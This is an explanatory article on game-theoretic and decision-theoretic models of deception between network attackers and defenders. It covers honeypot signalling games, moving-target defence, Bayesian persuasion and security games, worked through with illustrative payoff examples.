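# Game-theoretic and decision-theoretic models of deception between attackers and defenders

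## What turns deception into a game?

Attackers and defenders of computer systems both use deception. An attacker may send a forged email, or slip false data to a program that learns from data. A defender may set up fake machines among the real ones, or rearrange a network so often that an intruder's map of it goes out of date. Since at least 2008, researchers have modeled this deception with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They have also used decision theory, which studies how a single agent should choose under uncertainty. These models help determine, for example, how many fake machines a network needs or how often it should change.

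Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2019), in *A Game-theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy*, observe that firewalls, encryption and access rules do not keep every intruder out. An intruder who gets in undetected can study the network while its owner knows little about him, and the owner can use deception to reduce this imbalance.

### Two machines, one of them a decoy

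Suppose an intruder has entered a company's network and finds two machines, at addresses A and B. One holds the customer database, and the other is a decoy that the defender watches. The defender chose which address would hold the database before the intruder arrived. The intruder can attack A, attack B or leave.

At address A the database connects to the backups, so breaking into it there is worth 10 to him; at B it is worth 5. If he attacks the decoy he loses 5, because the defender records his tools and throws him out. Leaving brings him 0. The defender loses whatever he gains and gains whatever he loses, which makes this a zero-sum game. (All the numbers for this scene are invented for illustration; no study reports them.)

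| Intruder's payoff | He attacks A | He attacks B |
|---|---|---|
| Database at A | 10 | −5 |
| Database at B | −5 | 5 |

The example now has players, actions and payoffs, and the defender knows where the database is while the intruder does not. Game theorists use the word "type" for a fact that one player knows and the other doesn't. Here each machine's type is "real" or "decoy", and the intruder has only a belief about it, expressed as a probability. If he believes the database is at A with probability q, attacking A earns him 10q − 5(1 − q) = 15q − 5 on average, and attacking B earns him 5(1 − q) − 5q = 5 − 10q. Both attacks earn him 1 when q = 0.4, and at any other value of q one of them earns more, so he never leaves.

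Deception influences q. Pawlick and colleagues use a definition from the philosopher James Mahon, on which to deceive is to intentionally give another person a false belief or keep them in one, or to make them lose a true belief or stop them from gaining one. Because deception must be intentional, an old server that happens to look like a decoy deceives nobody in this sense. The definition is one of seven that Mahon reviews in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, and philosophers dispute its second half. Mahon reports the argument that if I hide part of the newspaper so that you never learn of a distant earthquake, I have only kept you ignorant, since you haven't come to believe anything false. This matters for security because much of what the field calls deception, such as adding noise to private data, leaves attackers uncertain without making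 them believe anything false in particular.

A false belief is also of little use to the defender unless the intruder acts on it. *Game-Theoretic and Machine Learning-based Approaches for Defensive Deception* (Zhu, Anwar and colleagues, 2021) describes the aim as manipulating the attacker's beliefs so that he decides badly. In the scene, the intruder changes what he does only if q crosses 0.4, so a ruse that lowers q from 0.3 to 0.1 leaves him attacking B.

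### Habits and responses

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* uses an example to distinguish situations that need game theory from those that don't. Someone who wants to kick a rock down a hill need only consider its weight, the slope and his own foot, but if he wants to kick a person down the hill, he must consider what that person expects and will do about it.

The simplest decision-theoretic model assumes that the intruder doesn't respond to the defender's strategy. Suppose the defender's logs show that 70 per cent of past intruders attacked A. If this rate stays fixed, she loses 15 × 0.7 − 5 = 5.5 on average by putting the database at A, and gains 10 × 0.7 − 5 = 2 on average by putting it at B. She should therefore put it at B every time. But an intruder who finds this out will attack B and take 5. A game-theoretic model includes his response to her strategy.

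Engineers usually measure risk as the probability of an event times the harm it would do. *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) starts from a complication: when an adversary watches the defender, that probability depends on what the defender does. *Learning Adaptive Defense Strategies* (2026) similarly treats decoy placement as a game because the defender can deploy only a few decoys and the attacker adapts to the defence he observes.

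Decision theory can also handle an intelligent opponent. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) describes a method in which the analyst puts herself in the opponent's place. She assigns probabilities to whatever she does not know about him, including his goals, resources and way of reasoning, and uses them to derive a probability for each action he might take. She then chooses her best action against that forecast, without requiring an equilibrium. In the scene, she needs only the probability that he attacks A. If it exceeds 0.4, the database is safer at B. Suppose she thinks he either follows the old habit, attacking A 70 per cent of the time, or has seen through her and will attack B. Then she should use B only if she gives the habit a probability above 4/7, or about 57 per cent.

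Banks and colleagues object that game theory usually assumes the players share knowledge that real opponents hide from each other, and that people often do not act as it prescribes. They add that its advice tends to be pessimistic and therefore expensive, since many opponents are less ruthless or less calculating than the theory assumes. Their own method relies on a forecast of the opponent's action, and a defender with a bad forecast is no better off than one who trusted her logs. They grant that this forecast is the hardest part of the method to obtain, and that none of their objections to game theory is decisive.

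### Best responses and equilibrium

A player's best response is the action that gives them the best outcome given what the other player does. If the database is at B, the intruder's best response is to attack B. The defender's best response to that attack is to move the database to A. The intruder should then attack A, and so on without end. The encyclopedia's example is a fugitive who must choose among three bridges while his pursuer waits at one of them. The pursuer can work out any reason the fugitive has for preferring one bridge.

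The circling ends at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. No fixed placement of the database can be part of one here, so the defender needs a mixed strategy, meaning that she chooses at random with set probabilities. She sets them so that the intruder has no reason to prefer either address, which happens at the value q = 0.4 found above, where both attacks earn him 1. The same calculation with her payoffs gives the probability that he attacks A, which is also 0.4. She should place the database less often at the address where its loss hurts more, because if she used a fair coin (q = 0.5), he would attack A every time and earn 2.5 instead of 1.

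In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, observes it and responds. Security models often make the defender the leader, on the assumption that attackers study a defence before they act. The defender's loss then depends on what the attacker can see. If he sees where the database is, her best option is to put it at B and lose 5. If he learns only her rule, 40 per cent at A and 60 per cent at B, she still loses no more than 1 on average. She could therefore publish the rule, as long as she kept the outcome of the draw secret.

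At this equilibrium nobody believes anything false. The intruder knows the exact probabilities but not the outcome of the draw, so the defender deceives him only in the disputed sense of keeping him from a true belief. Making a rational opponent believe something false requires a model with more structure. One example is a signalling game, in which an informed sender chooses a signal and an uninformed receiver acts on it. Gould and Vamvoudakis (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Honey-X Deception in Zero-Sum Games*, instead model a deceiver who knows the true payoff table and a victim who sees an altered one. They prove that a deceiver who wants a guarantee against every possible choice by the victim gains nothing from the alteration and should play the equilibrium of the true game. To profit from the alteration, he has to predict how the victim will choose, and they assume the victim plays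 safe according to the table he sees. Suspicion alone does not help such a victim, because if he guards against the worst alteration of a known maximum size, he chooses exactly as a trusting victim would.

Beliefs can also change during a game, and Bayes' rule states how they should. To find the new probability of a hypothesis after an observation, multiply its old probability by the chance of the observation if the hypothesis is true, and divide by the overall chance of the observation. Suppose that a decoy answers slowly half the time and a real machine a quarter of the time, and that the intruder has time to test only A. If A answers slowly, his belief that the database is there falls from 0.4 to

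(0.4 × 0.25) / (0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.25,

so he attacks B and expects 2.5. If A answers promptly, the belief rises to 0.5, and he attacks A and again expects 2.5. One weak clue has raised his prospects from 1 to 2.5, provided that the defender keeps to her old rule. If she knows about the clue, she does better to put the database at A only about 31 per cent of the time, which holds him to about 1.9.

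### Who knows what

The decoy in the scene is a honeypot, a monitored system with no legitimate use, so any contact with it is suspicious. Only the defender knows which machines are honeypots. *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* (2025) distinguishes low-interaction honeypots, which are cheap and mainly detect attacks, from high-interaction ones, which imitate a full system to record everything the intruder does.

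In a moving-target defence, the defender changes the system's configuration over time to keep the attacker uncertain about its current state. What the attacker learned last week may no longer hold. Zhuang's (2015) dissertation presents this as a remedy for the advantage attackers gain from static systems. NIST's glossary entry *moving target defense* gives two further purposes, to shorten the time in which attackers can act and to make their probing require more resources.

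In attacks on learning systems, the roles are reversed and the attacker deceives the defender. A learning system derives its behaviour from data, and an attacker who inserts or alters some of that data knows which items are false, while the system's owner does not. Adversarial machine learning is the study of such attacks and of defences against them. Some learning systems also receive a number rating each action, called a reward signal if higher is better or a cost signal if lower is better, and adjust their behaviour to improve it. An attacker who can change this signal before it reaches the learner may know the true value, while the learner has only the false one. The learner keeps estimates of which action is best, and a model can treat a false estimate much as it treats a false belief, even though the learner has no beliefs in the everyday sense.

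### Six kinds of defensive deception

Pawlick and colleagues surveyed 24 papers from 2008 to 2018 and sorted the deception in them into six kinds, using four features that anyone who builds a game has to specify: private information, actors, actions and duration.

The survey's broadest division is by private information, according to whether the deceiver hides something real or shows something false. It borrows biologists' terms for the two. Crypsis is when an animal escapes notice, and mimesis is when it attracts notice by looking like some other well-known thing. The survey then divides crypsis by actors and actions. A defender can alter the thing she wants to hide ("intensive" deception) or hide it behind other things and other people ("extensive"). She can do this with information, usually by adding noise, or with motion, by changing the thing over time or drawing its state at random.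 The survey divides mimesis by duration into static deception, which lasts one encounter, and dynamic deception, which continues over several.

| Kind | Features | Example | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Cryptic, intensive, information | A phone reports a slightly false position to a location service | 4 |
| Moving-target defence | Cryptic, intensive, motion | A network owner places intrusion detectors at random | 4 |
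| Obfuscation | Cryptic, extensive, information | A browser add-on issues random searches to bury the real ones | 4 |
| Mixing | Cryptic, extensive, motion | Cars swap pseudonyms at a junction, so that nobody can trace a journey | 3 |
| Honey-x | Mimetic, static | A honeypot looks like an ordinary server | 6 |
| Attacker engagement | Mimetic, dynamic | A defender lets an intruder go on thinking that he is undetected, and watches him | 3 |

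"Honey-x" stands for honeypots and their relatives, such as honeynets and honeytokens. The survey distinguishes it from obfuscation by the defender's purpose. Adding fifty dummy machines to make the real one hard to find is obfuscation, while adding one machine to draw the intruder in is honey-x. A defence can also belong to two kinds at once. In the scene above, the decoy is a honeypot, but the random choice of address is what the survey calls motion, which belongs to moving-target defence. Papers use the terms inconsistently. One of the 24 uses "obfuscation" for what the survey classifies as perturbation, because the user adds noise to the valuable data itself.

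The features are useful mainly because they narrow the choice of model. A defender who wants to create a false belief needs a game that models the attacker's beliefs explicitly, such as a signalling game. Where many people hide behind one another, as in mixing, the defenders also have conflicting interests, since each would like the others to bear the burden. In practice, the choice of game only loosely matched the kind of deception, and most of the papers used Stackelberg or Nash games.

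By a count of the survey's appendix, 15 of the 24 papers model hiding something and nine model showing something false. On the stricter view that Mahon reports, most of this literature is therefore about keeping attackers ignorant rather than deceiving them. Pawlick and colleagues suggest that crypsis is more common because all privacy research aims at it, because randomising is straightforward, and perhaps because planting falsehoods raises more ethical doubts. A company that publishes a false count of its servers, for example, misleads other people as well as attackers.

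The survey leaves out malicious deception, defences against it, and deception in physical security, and it gives attacks on learning systems a single sentence. Zhu and colleagues cover machine learning at length, but they also take the defender's side and treat learning mainly as a way to make better decoys and predict attackers. The four features, however, don't require the deceiver to be the defender. An attacker who keeps sending a learner false rewards shows something false over many encounters, so the attack has the features of attacker engagement with the roles reversed.

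## How can a signal mislead an attacker who expects deception?

An intruder who knows that defenders use decoys will not simply trust a machine's appearance, but a false appearance can still mislead him. In a signalling game, the attacker knows the defender's habits, including how often she lies, but he doesn't know whether she is lying about the machine in front of him.

### The order of moves

In the simplest honeypot game, the players go through four steps for each machine:

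1. Chance determines the machine's type, real or honeypot. (Textbooks say that "nature draws the type".) Both players know the probabilities, but only the defender learns the result.
2. The defender labels the machine "real" or "honeypot". The label stands for whatever she controls and he can see, such as the machine's name, its files and the services it offers.
3. The attacker reads the label and updates his belief about the type by Bayes' rule.
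4. He attacks or leaves, and both players receive payoffs that depend on the machine's type and on his choice.

*Deception by Design* (Pawlick and Zhu, 2015) states the conditions for a solution, called a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. For each type of machine, the defender must choose a label that is best for her given the attacker's strategy. For each label, the attacker must choose an action that is best for him given what he believes after seeing it. His beliefs must follow from Bayes' rule, applied to how she actually labels her machines, wherever the rule gives an answer.

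Game theorists classify these equilibria by how much the attacker learns from the labels. In a pooling equilibrium, both types carry the same label, so the attacker learns nothing. In a separating equilibrium, each type has its own label, so the attacker learns the type. In a partly separating, or hybrid, equilibrium, the defender gives the two types the same label only some of the time, so the attacker learns something about the type but cannot be sure of it.

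Pawlick and Zhu associate pooling with deceptive behaviour and separating with truthful behaviour. This holds as long as "truthful" refers to what the attacker learns. A defender who labels every honeypot "real" and every real machine "honeypot" always lies, but an attacker who knows this can identify every machine by reversing the labels.

### Counting decoys

Suppose an attacker gains 10 by attacking a real machine, loses 30 by attacking a honeypot and gets nothing if he leaves. (The payoffs in this example and its later variations are illustrative, and no study reports them.) If all the machines look alike and a share h of them are honeypots, each attack earns him on average

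10(1 − h) − 30h = 10 − 40h.

This is positive when h is below 10/(10 + 30), or 25 per cent. The table shows the effect of adding honeypots to a network with nine real machines.

| Honeypots | Share of all machines | Attacker's average payoff per attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18% | 2.7 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 |
| 4 | 31% | −2.3 |

Three honeypots leave the attacker indifferent between attacking and leaving. A fourth deters him from attacking any of the thirteen machines, although nine are real. He knows that four are decoys but not which ones.

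Pawlick and Zhu prove that the threshold in their game equals the attacker's gain from attacking a real machine divided by the sum of that gain and his loss from attacking a honeypot, both measured relative to leaving. In their numerical example, the threshold falls between 40 and 41 per cent honeypots. The attacker's payoff changes smoothly there because he gets the same from attacking as from leaving, but the defender's payoff jumps because she strongly prefers that he leave. A single extra honeypot can therefore raise her payoff sharply if it moves the network past the threshold.

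### Why free labels tell the attacker nothing useful

Suppose that, instead of making all the machines look alike, the defender labels each one truthfully. The attacker then attacks the machines labelled "real" and avoids the others. But this lets her protect a real machine by calling it a honeypot, or catch him by calling a honeypot real. Since she gains from either lie, truthful labelling cannot be an equilibrium. The same reasoning rules out labelling every machine falsely. Pawlick and Zhu accordingly find no separating equilibrium in their game.

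Partial honesty doesn't help either. Suppose the attacker attacks machines with one label more often than machines with the other. The defender wants him to attack her honeypots rather than her real machines, so if labels are free, she will give every honeypot the label he attacks more and every real machine the other label. The labels then reveal the types exactly, and he should switch to attacking the label he had attacked less. In equilibrium, therefore, he must attack machines equally often whichever label they have.

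The labels can still shift the attacker's beliefs a little. With nine real machines and two honeypots, the defender might label six machines "real" and five "honeypot", with one actual honeypot in each group. Honeypots would then make up 17 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second. Both shares are below 25 per cent, so the attacker attacks whichever label he sees, and the information is of no use to him.

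A pooling equilibrium also depends on what the attacker would believe if he saw a label that the defender never uses. Bayes' rule cannot determine this belief, because it would require dividing zero by zero, and the definition of equilibrium allows any belief that keeps both players' strategies optimal. Suppose she labels every machine "real". With two honeypots in the network, he must believe that a machine labelled "honeypot" would have at most a 25 per cent chance of being one. If he thought the chance was higher, he would avoid the machine, and she would put that label on all her real machines. With four honeypots, he must put the chance at 25 per cent or more, because otherwise he would attack the machine, and she would put that label on her honeypots. It makes no difference which label she puts on every machine, since he ignores it.

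Economists call messages that are free to send and impossible to verify "cheap talk". The standard model is Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), in which an informed sender advises a receiver whose interests partly overlap with the sender's. The sender can credibly indicate only a range in which the truth lies, and messages become less precise as the two players' interests diverge. Pure opponents can't communicate anything useful this way. But the defender's own technician could fully trust the label "honeypot", because he and the defender both want him to avoid the decoys.

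Many conflicts lie between these extremes. *Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2019) models a defender who can signal her ability to retaliate but cannot be sure who attacked her. In some equilibria, noisy signals deter the attacker and raise her expected payoff. In another, they raise her expected payoff even though they lead him to attack more. Unlike the players in the honeypot game, these two are not pure opponents, because an attack followed by retaliation can hurt both.

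Lies that take no resources to send can also fool opponents who don't reason through the game. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) starts from the Allies' feint at Calais before the Normandy landings and allows some players to be less than fully rational. In some of the main cases, rational players exploit the others but are not fooled themselves.

### Real machines that imitate honeypots

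Rowe, Custy and Duong point out in *Defending Cyberspace with Fake Honeypots* that attackers avoid honeypots because these can expose their methods and make poor bases for further attacks. A defender might therefore scare attackers away by making an ordinary computer look like a honeypot.

Carroll and Grosu (2011), in *A Game Theoretic Investigation of Deception in Network Security*, put both kinds of disguise into one signalling game. Their defender can present a real machine as a honeypot or a honeypot as a real machine, and as Pawlick and colleagues note, she pays nothing for either. Pawlick and Zhu adapted this game for their own, leaving out an option that allowed the attacker to test a machine first. In their version, the payoffs have six parts:

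| Event | Effect on the attacker | Effect on the defender |
|---|---|---|
| He attacks a real machine | Gains its value v, pays the cost of attacking c | Loses the cost of the break-in |
| He attacks a honeypot | Pays c and a further loss d | Gains from observing him |
| He leaves a real machine alone | None | Gains from the avoided attack |

In these terms, the threshold is (v − c)/(v + d). In the earlier example, v = 12, c = 2 and d = 28, so the threshold is 25 per cent. If the defender raises the cost of attacking from 2 to 4, for instance by patching the easiest weaknesses, the threshold drops to 20 per cent. With nine real machines, the defender then needs three honeypots to deter the attacker instead of four.

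The pooling equilibria have the same labels on both sides of the threshold, but below it the attacker always attacks, and above it he always leaves. According to Pawlick and colleagues, Carroll and Grosu's game also has no separating equilibria, but it has hybrid ones, in which the defender has a reason to partly reveal the types. If the attacker cannot test machines, the argument about free labels limits what partial revelation can achieve, because he must still attack both labels equally often.

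In the model, fake honeypots protect a defender only if the network has enough true honeypots or the attacker believes that it does. If a defender with nine real machines and no decoys labels all nine "honeypot", an attacker who knows there are no decoys will attack them all.

Hossain and Calboreanu (2026), in *From Reconnaissance to Response*, object that models like Carroll and Grosu's use arbitrary constants as payoffs, with no link to measured risks or financial losses. The choice of constants changes the advice. If attacking a honeypot reduced the attacker's payoff by 20 instead of 30 in the first example, the deterrence threshold would rise to 33 per cent, and four honeypots would no longer protect nine real machines. Hossain and Calboreanu instead estimate payoffs from standard vulnerability scores and from simulated losses based on the 2023 attack on the casino company MGM Resorts.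 This mainly improves the estimate of the defender's potential losses, but the deterrence threshold depends on the attacker's potential gains and losses, which the defender can rarely observe.

The defender can also be the receiver of signals. In a model by Mohammadi and colleagues (2016), described by Pawlick and colleagues, the defender places a fake user account, or avatar, in a social network. Other accounts may be legitimate or compromised, and each approaches the avatar in a suspicious or unsuspicious way. The avatar's operator sees only this behaviour and decides whether to raise an alert. Raising an alert brings a greater loss than staying silent, but the difference is the same for both types of account, and the receiver bears it. It therefore doesn't penalize lying, and the game has no separating equilibria. In the pooling equilibria, the operator raises an alert if compromised accounts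 are common enough at the start. For example, if a missed attacker meant a loss of 20 and a false alarm a loss of 5, the operator should raise an alert whenever more than 20 per cent of accounts were compromised.

### When disguise has a price

Separating equilibria can appear once the penalty for sending a false signal is large enough. *Deception-Based Game Theoretical Approach to Mitigate DoS Attacks* (Çeker, Zhuang and colleagues, 2016) extends Carroll and Grosu's game to denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker floods a server with requests until legitimate users cannot reach it. The defender incurs a penalty for a false signal. A disguise can also reduce the service her customers get, because a real server posing as a honeypot must appear to slow down.

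In one of their equilibria every machine shows its true type, and the attacker attacks the real ones and leaves the honeypots alone. Rearranged, their conditions for this outcome are as follows:

- The damage from an attack on a real server is no greater than the full cost of disguising it, meaning the fee plus the lost service.
- The benefit of watching an attacker in a honeypot is no greater than the full cost of disguising the honeypot.
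- The attacker gains at least as much from attacking a real server as the attack costs him.

The defender is honest in this equilibrium because each lie would cost her more than it brought in.

Çeker and colleagues computed the equilibria for many combinations of the attacker's and the defender's traffic rates. They set the damage from an attack at 4,000 units, its cost to the attacker at 600 and the fee for a false signal at 50. When the attacker's rate was below roughly half the defender's service rate, the defender did not need deception. At higher rates, real machines and honeypots both sent the "honeypot" signal, and the attacker either attacked them all or retreated from them all. In these pooling equilibria, he always retreated if only one machine in ten was real. In a separate calculation, a high enough fee made a honeypot signal its true type. Çeker and colleagues acknowledge that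 the threshold of one half depends on the chosen parameters.

When the defender loses less by disguising a machine, she may disguise only some of her honeypots. In an example with the same payoffs of 10 and 30, each machine is a honeypot with probability 0.4, and the game is zero-sum except for the defender's losses from disguise. She loses 6 by making a honeypot look real. She loses 12 by making a real machine look like a honeypot, which is more than she would lose from any attack on that machine.

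If she disguised every honeypot, 40 per cent of the real-looking machines would be decoys and the attacker would leave them all alone. She could then skip the disguise on any one honeypot and save 6 without changing what he did. If she disguised none, he would attack every real-looking machine, and a disguised honeypot would earn her 30 − 6 = 24. So she disguises half of them. The share of decoys among the real-looking machines is then

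(0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6) = 0.25,

which leaves him indifferent. He attacks one real-looking machine in five, so a disguised honeypot earns her 0.2 × 30 = 6 on average, exactly the price of the disguise. This is a partly separating equilibrium: an undisguised honeypot reveals itself, while a real-looking machine remains in doubt.

In practice, a defender may have little control over how her real machines look, because they have work to do. *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* uses a machine's apparent activity as the signal and assumes that a fixed fraction of the real machines are busy. The defender chooses only how active her honeypots appear. Keeping a honeypot busy costs extra, but she learns more from an attack on a busy one. If the real machines include both busy and quiet ones, every equilibrium is partly separating.

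The outcome then depends on the share of honeypots. While they are few, they all act busy, and the attacker attacks everything. With the payoffs of 10 and 30 and half the real machines busy, this lasts until honeypots make up

(0.5 × 10) / (0.5 × 10 + 30),

or about 14 per cent of the network. The limit is below 25 per cent because the honeypots are hiding among only half of the real machines. Beyond it, some honeypots act quiet, and the attacker attacks every quiet machine but only some of the busy ones. Once honeypots pass a second, higher threshold, he leaves the quiet machines alone and attacks busy ones just often enough to repay the defender for keeping her honeypots busy.

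### Right on average

In all these equilibria the attacker's beliefs are correct on average, however the defender signals. Let h be the probability that a machine is a honeypot, and let P(s) be the probability that it shows signal s. After seeing s, the attacker believes that it is a honeypot with probability P(honeypot and s)/P(s). To find his average belief, weight the belief after each signal by how often the signal occurs:

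Σ P(s) × P(honeypot and s)/P(s) = Σ P(honeypot and s) = h.

The attacker's average belief after the signal (the expected posterior) equals his belief before it (the prior). The partly disguised network, which has fifteen machines, six of them honeypots, is an example.

| Machines | Number | Attacker's belief that each is a honeypot |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 9 | 25% |
| Honeypots that look real | 3 | 25% |
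| Honeypots without a disguise | 3 | 100% |

Across all fifteen machines, his average belief that a machine is a honeypot is (12 × 25 + 3 × 100)/15 = 40 per cent, the same as before he looked. But for each disguised honeypot, his belief has moved away from the truth, from 40 to 25 per cent. Pawlick and colleagues refer to such cases when they note that a sender can create a specific false belief in some equilibria.

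But the defender cannot mislead the attacker about her honeypots as a group. Averaged over all six, his belief that they are honeypots rises from 40 to 62.5 per cent. Whatever signals she chooses, a well-informed attacker's average belief about the honeypots either stays the same or moves towards the truth. That average equals the average of his squared beliefs over all machines, divided by h. The average of the squares is at least the square of the average, which is h², so his average belief about the honeypots is at least h, his starting belief.

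Deception in equilibrium therefore works by preventing the attacker from learning. With four honeypots among thirteen machines, truthful labels would let him pick out the nine real ones and earn 90. If the machines all look alike, he earns nothing, even though he is right about the number of honeypots. Under the stricter definition of deception, which requires a false belief, the defender hasn't deceived him.

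The result depends on the attacker knowing both the true share of honeypots and the defender's strategy. Suppose six of fifteen identical machines are honeypots, but the attacker believes only one in ten is. He will attack them all, expecting to gain 6 per machine on average, and will lose 6 instead.

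## How much should the defender assume that the attacker knows?

The attacker in the signalling games knows how many honeypots there are and how the defender labels her machines. Real attackers may know more or much less, and the best defence depends on how much they know. The table orders attackers from best-informed to worst-informed.

| What the attacker knows | What the defender should do |
|---|---|
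| Her rule, and sometimes the outcome of the draw | Randomise, unless leaks are very likely |
| Her rule, which she cannot break | Disguise some real machines and let him know it |
| Her habits, which she could break at any time | Rely on the number of honeypots, since free labels mean nothing to him |
| Only what the machines look like | Lie about as many machines as possible |
| A different game from the one she is playing | Find his mistake and act on it |

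Most security models assume that the attacker knows the defender's probabilities but sees nothing of the actual deployment. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues) calls partial sight of the deployment a significant concern in practice. In the two-machine example, the defender puts the database at A 40 per cent of the time, which limits the intruder's average payoff to 1. (The payoffs in these examples are again illustrative, except where a source is named.) Suppose he has a one-in-ten chance of learning the actual address. When he learns it, he earns 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7 on average, so his overall average rises to 0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.6. The 40 per cent rule remains the defender's best choice until the chance of a leak passes two in three. Above that, her best choice is to always keep the database at B and lose 5.

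### Committing to a rule

The attacker in the earlier example gains 10 from a real machine and loses 30 on a honeypot, so he attacks only when the chance of a honeypot is below 25 per cent. Of 100 machines, 10 are honeypots. If all 100 look alike, he attacks them all and gains 90 × 10 − 10 × 30 = 600. If the defender loses 20 from each break-in, twice the attacker's gain, and gains 30 from each attack on a honeypot, her net loss is 90 × 20 − 10 × 30 = 1,500.

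Now the defender announces a rule and commits to it. She will make all ten honeypots look suspect, along with 30 of the 90 real machines, picked at random. The attacker sees 40 suspect machines, of which exactly a quarter are honeypots. At that ratio, attacking them earns him nothing on average. Models of commitment usually assume that an indifferent follower does what the leader prefers, so the attacker leaves the suspect machines alone and attacks the other 60.

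| Policy | What he attacks | He earns | She loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All machines look alike | All 100 | 600 | 1,500 |
| Only the honeypots look suspect | 90 real machines | 900 | 1,800 |
| The honeypots and 30 real machines look suspect | 60 real machines | 600 | 1,200 |

The rule raises the defender's payoff by 300 and leaves the attacker's unchanged. The 40 attacks he gives up would have gained him 30 × 10 − 10 × 30 = 0 and lost her 30 × 20 − 10 × 30 = 300. If she doesn't want to depend on his indifference, she can disguise 29 real machines instead of 30. He would then lose a little by attacking the suspect group, but she would suffer one more break-in.

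*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the general theory of such rules. In its example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to decide correctly, so she convicts if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. Without an investigation she would always acquit, and with one that always revealed the truth she would convict 30 per cent of the time. The prosecutor instead designs an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. It points to guilt in 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60 per cent of cases. Half of these defendants are guilty, so the judge convicts them all, although she knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

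As in the signalling games, the judge's average belief must equal her starting belief. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that Bayes' rule sets no other limit, because for any spread of beliefs with that average, some signal produces it. In the prosecutor's solution, the judge is indifferent between convicting and acquitting when she convicts, as the attacker in the network is when he passes over a suspect machine. When she acquits, she is certain that the defendant is innocent, just as the attacker is certain that the 60 machines he attacks are real.

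A law obliges the prosecutor to report the full result, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume throughout that the sender cannot distort or conceal it. No such law binds the owner of a network. Once the attacker has decided to avoid suspect machines, the owner saves 20 with each further real machine she makes look suspect and gains 30 with each honeypot she makes look ordinary. If the attacker expects her to do either, he will no longer believe that a quarter of the suspect machines are honeypots, so he attacks them all and she loses 1,500 again. Without commitment, the example is the same as the signalling game with free labels.

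### Persuasion in security games

*Exploring Information Asymmetry in Two-Stage Security Games* (Xu, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2015) applies persuasion to the assignment of air marshals to flights. With nine marshals for 20 equally important flights, each flight has a marshal 45 per cent of the time. If the attacker targets an unprotected flight, he gains 1 and the defender loses 2; if the flight is protected, he loses 1 and she gains 1. He expects to gain only 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1 from an attack, but that is enough for him to attack, and she loses 0.65 on average.

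Suppose instead that the captain always announces a marshal when one is aboard, and also does so on nine in eleven of the flights without one. Passengers then hear the announcement on 90 per cent of flights, and it is true on half of those. An attacker who hears it is indifferent between attacking and not attacking, and does not attack. On the other 10 per cent of flights he knows that there is no marshal and attacks, so the defender loses 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 on average. The attacker's expected payoff is still 0.1.

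In general, the attacker's expected payoff under the defender's best scheme is the same as it would be without signals. Xu and colleagues also prove that the defender gains nothing in a zero-sum game, because there is no outcome that both players want to avoid. The 100-machine example works only because a break-in hurts the defender more than it helps the attacker. In their simulations of more than 20,000 random games, persuasion did better than the best defence without it, and the advantage was much larger where the defender would otherwise have expected a loss.

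The defender can also use persuasion to attract an attack. Suppose that 40 of the 100 machines are honeypots, and that the defender loses 10 from a break-in and gains 60 from catching an intruder. If the machines all look alike, the attacker leaves. But the defender can commit to making 20 of the honeypots look suspect and the other 20 look like the 60 real machines. One-quarter of the ordinary-looking machines are then honeypots, which makes the attacker indifferent between attacking that group and leaving. If the attacker attacks it, the defender gets 20 × 60 − 60 × 10 = 600.

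Xu and colleagues argue that the defender will keep her word because an attacker who catches her cheating will ignore her signals from then on. This argument holds only if they meet many times and the attacker can check whether she cheated. It therefore applies better to airlines, whose flights he can watch for months, than to a network that he enters once. *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (2025) similarly recommends signalling games for a single encounter and Stackelberg games for repeated ones.

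### Attackers who believe what they see

In *The Role of Deception in Decision Theory*, Greenberg (1982) describes a victim who faces a decision problem in which an opponent has chosen the state of the world. Deception makes the victim misjudge the probability of each state. Greenberg defines the value of the deception from the payoff table and these misjudged probabilities, and illustrates it with a simplified account of the planning for Normandy.

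In the two-machine scene, a false belief does the intruder no harm while the defender keeps to her 40 per cent rule, because both attacks earn him 1 whatever he believes. To benefit from his error, she has to give up the rule. She might keep the database at B and plant forged notes that place it at A. If he believes them, he attacks A and loses 5, and if he sees through them, he attacks B and gains 5. With the opposite lie, where the database is at A and the notes point to B, she gains just as much if it works but loses 10 if it fails. She therefore does better to plant notes that point to the machine where the database would be worth more.

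Suppose some intruders believe the notes and the rest know her policy. Compared with the safe rule, on which she loses 1, the better lie improves her result by 6 against a believer and worsens it by 4 against anyone else. She should therefore lie if the share of believers exceeds 4/(6 + 4), or 40 per cent. Below that she should ignore the believers and randomise. An intruder who knows her policy isn't fooled, as in some cases of Crawford's model of lying, and he even benefits from the believers. He earns 5 instead of 1 when she lies, because she has designed her defence for them.

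*Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (Suttle, Milzman and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that crosses a grid towards one of several possible goals while an observer guesses the goal and can block paths or make them harder to travel. The observer expects the agent to take roughly the most efficient route and doesn't suspect deception, so the agent chooses routes that give the observer little useful information. In the experiments, this agent reached its goal more efficiently than one that planned for the worst intervention, provided that the observer intervened during a critical stage of the journey. The advantage might be smaller against an observer who expected deception.

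### When the players disagree about the game

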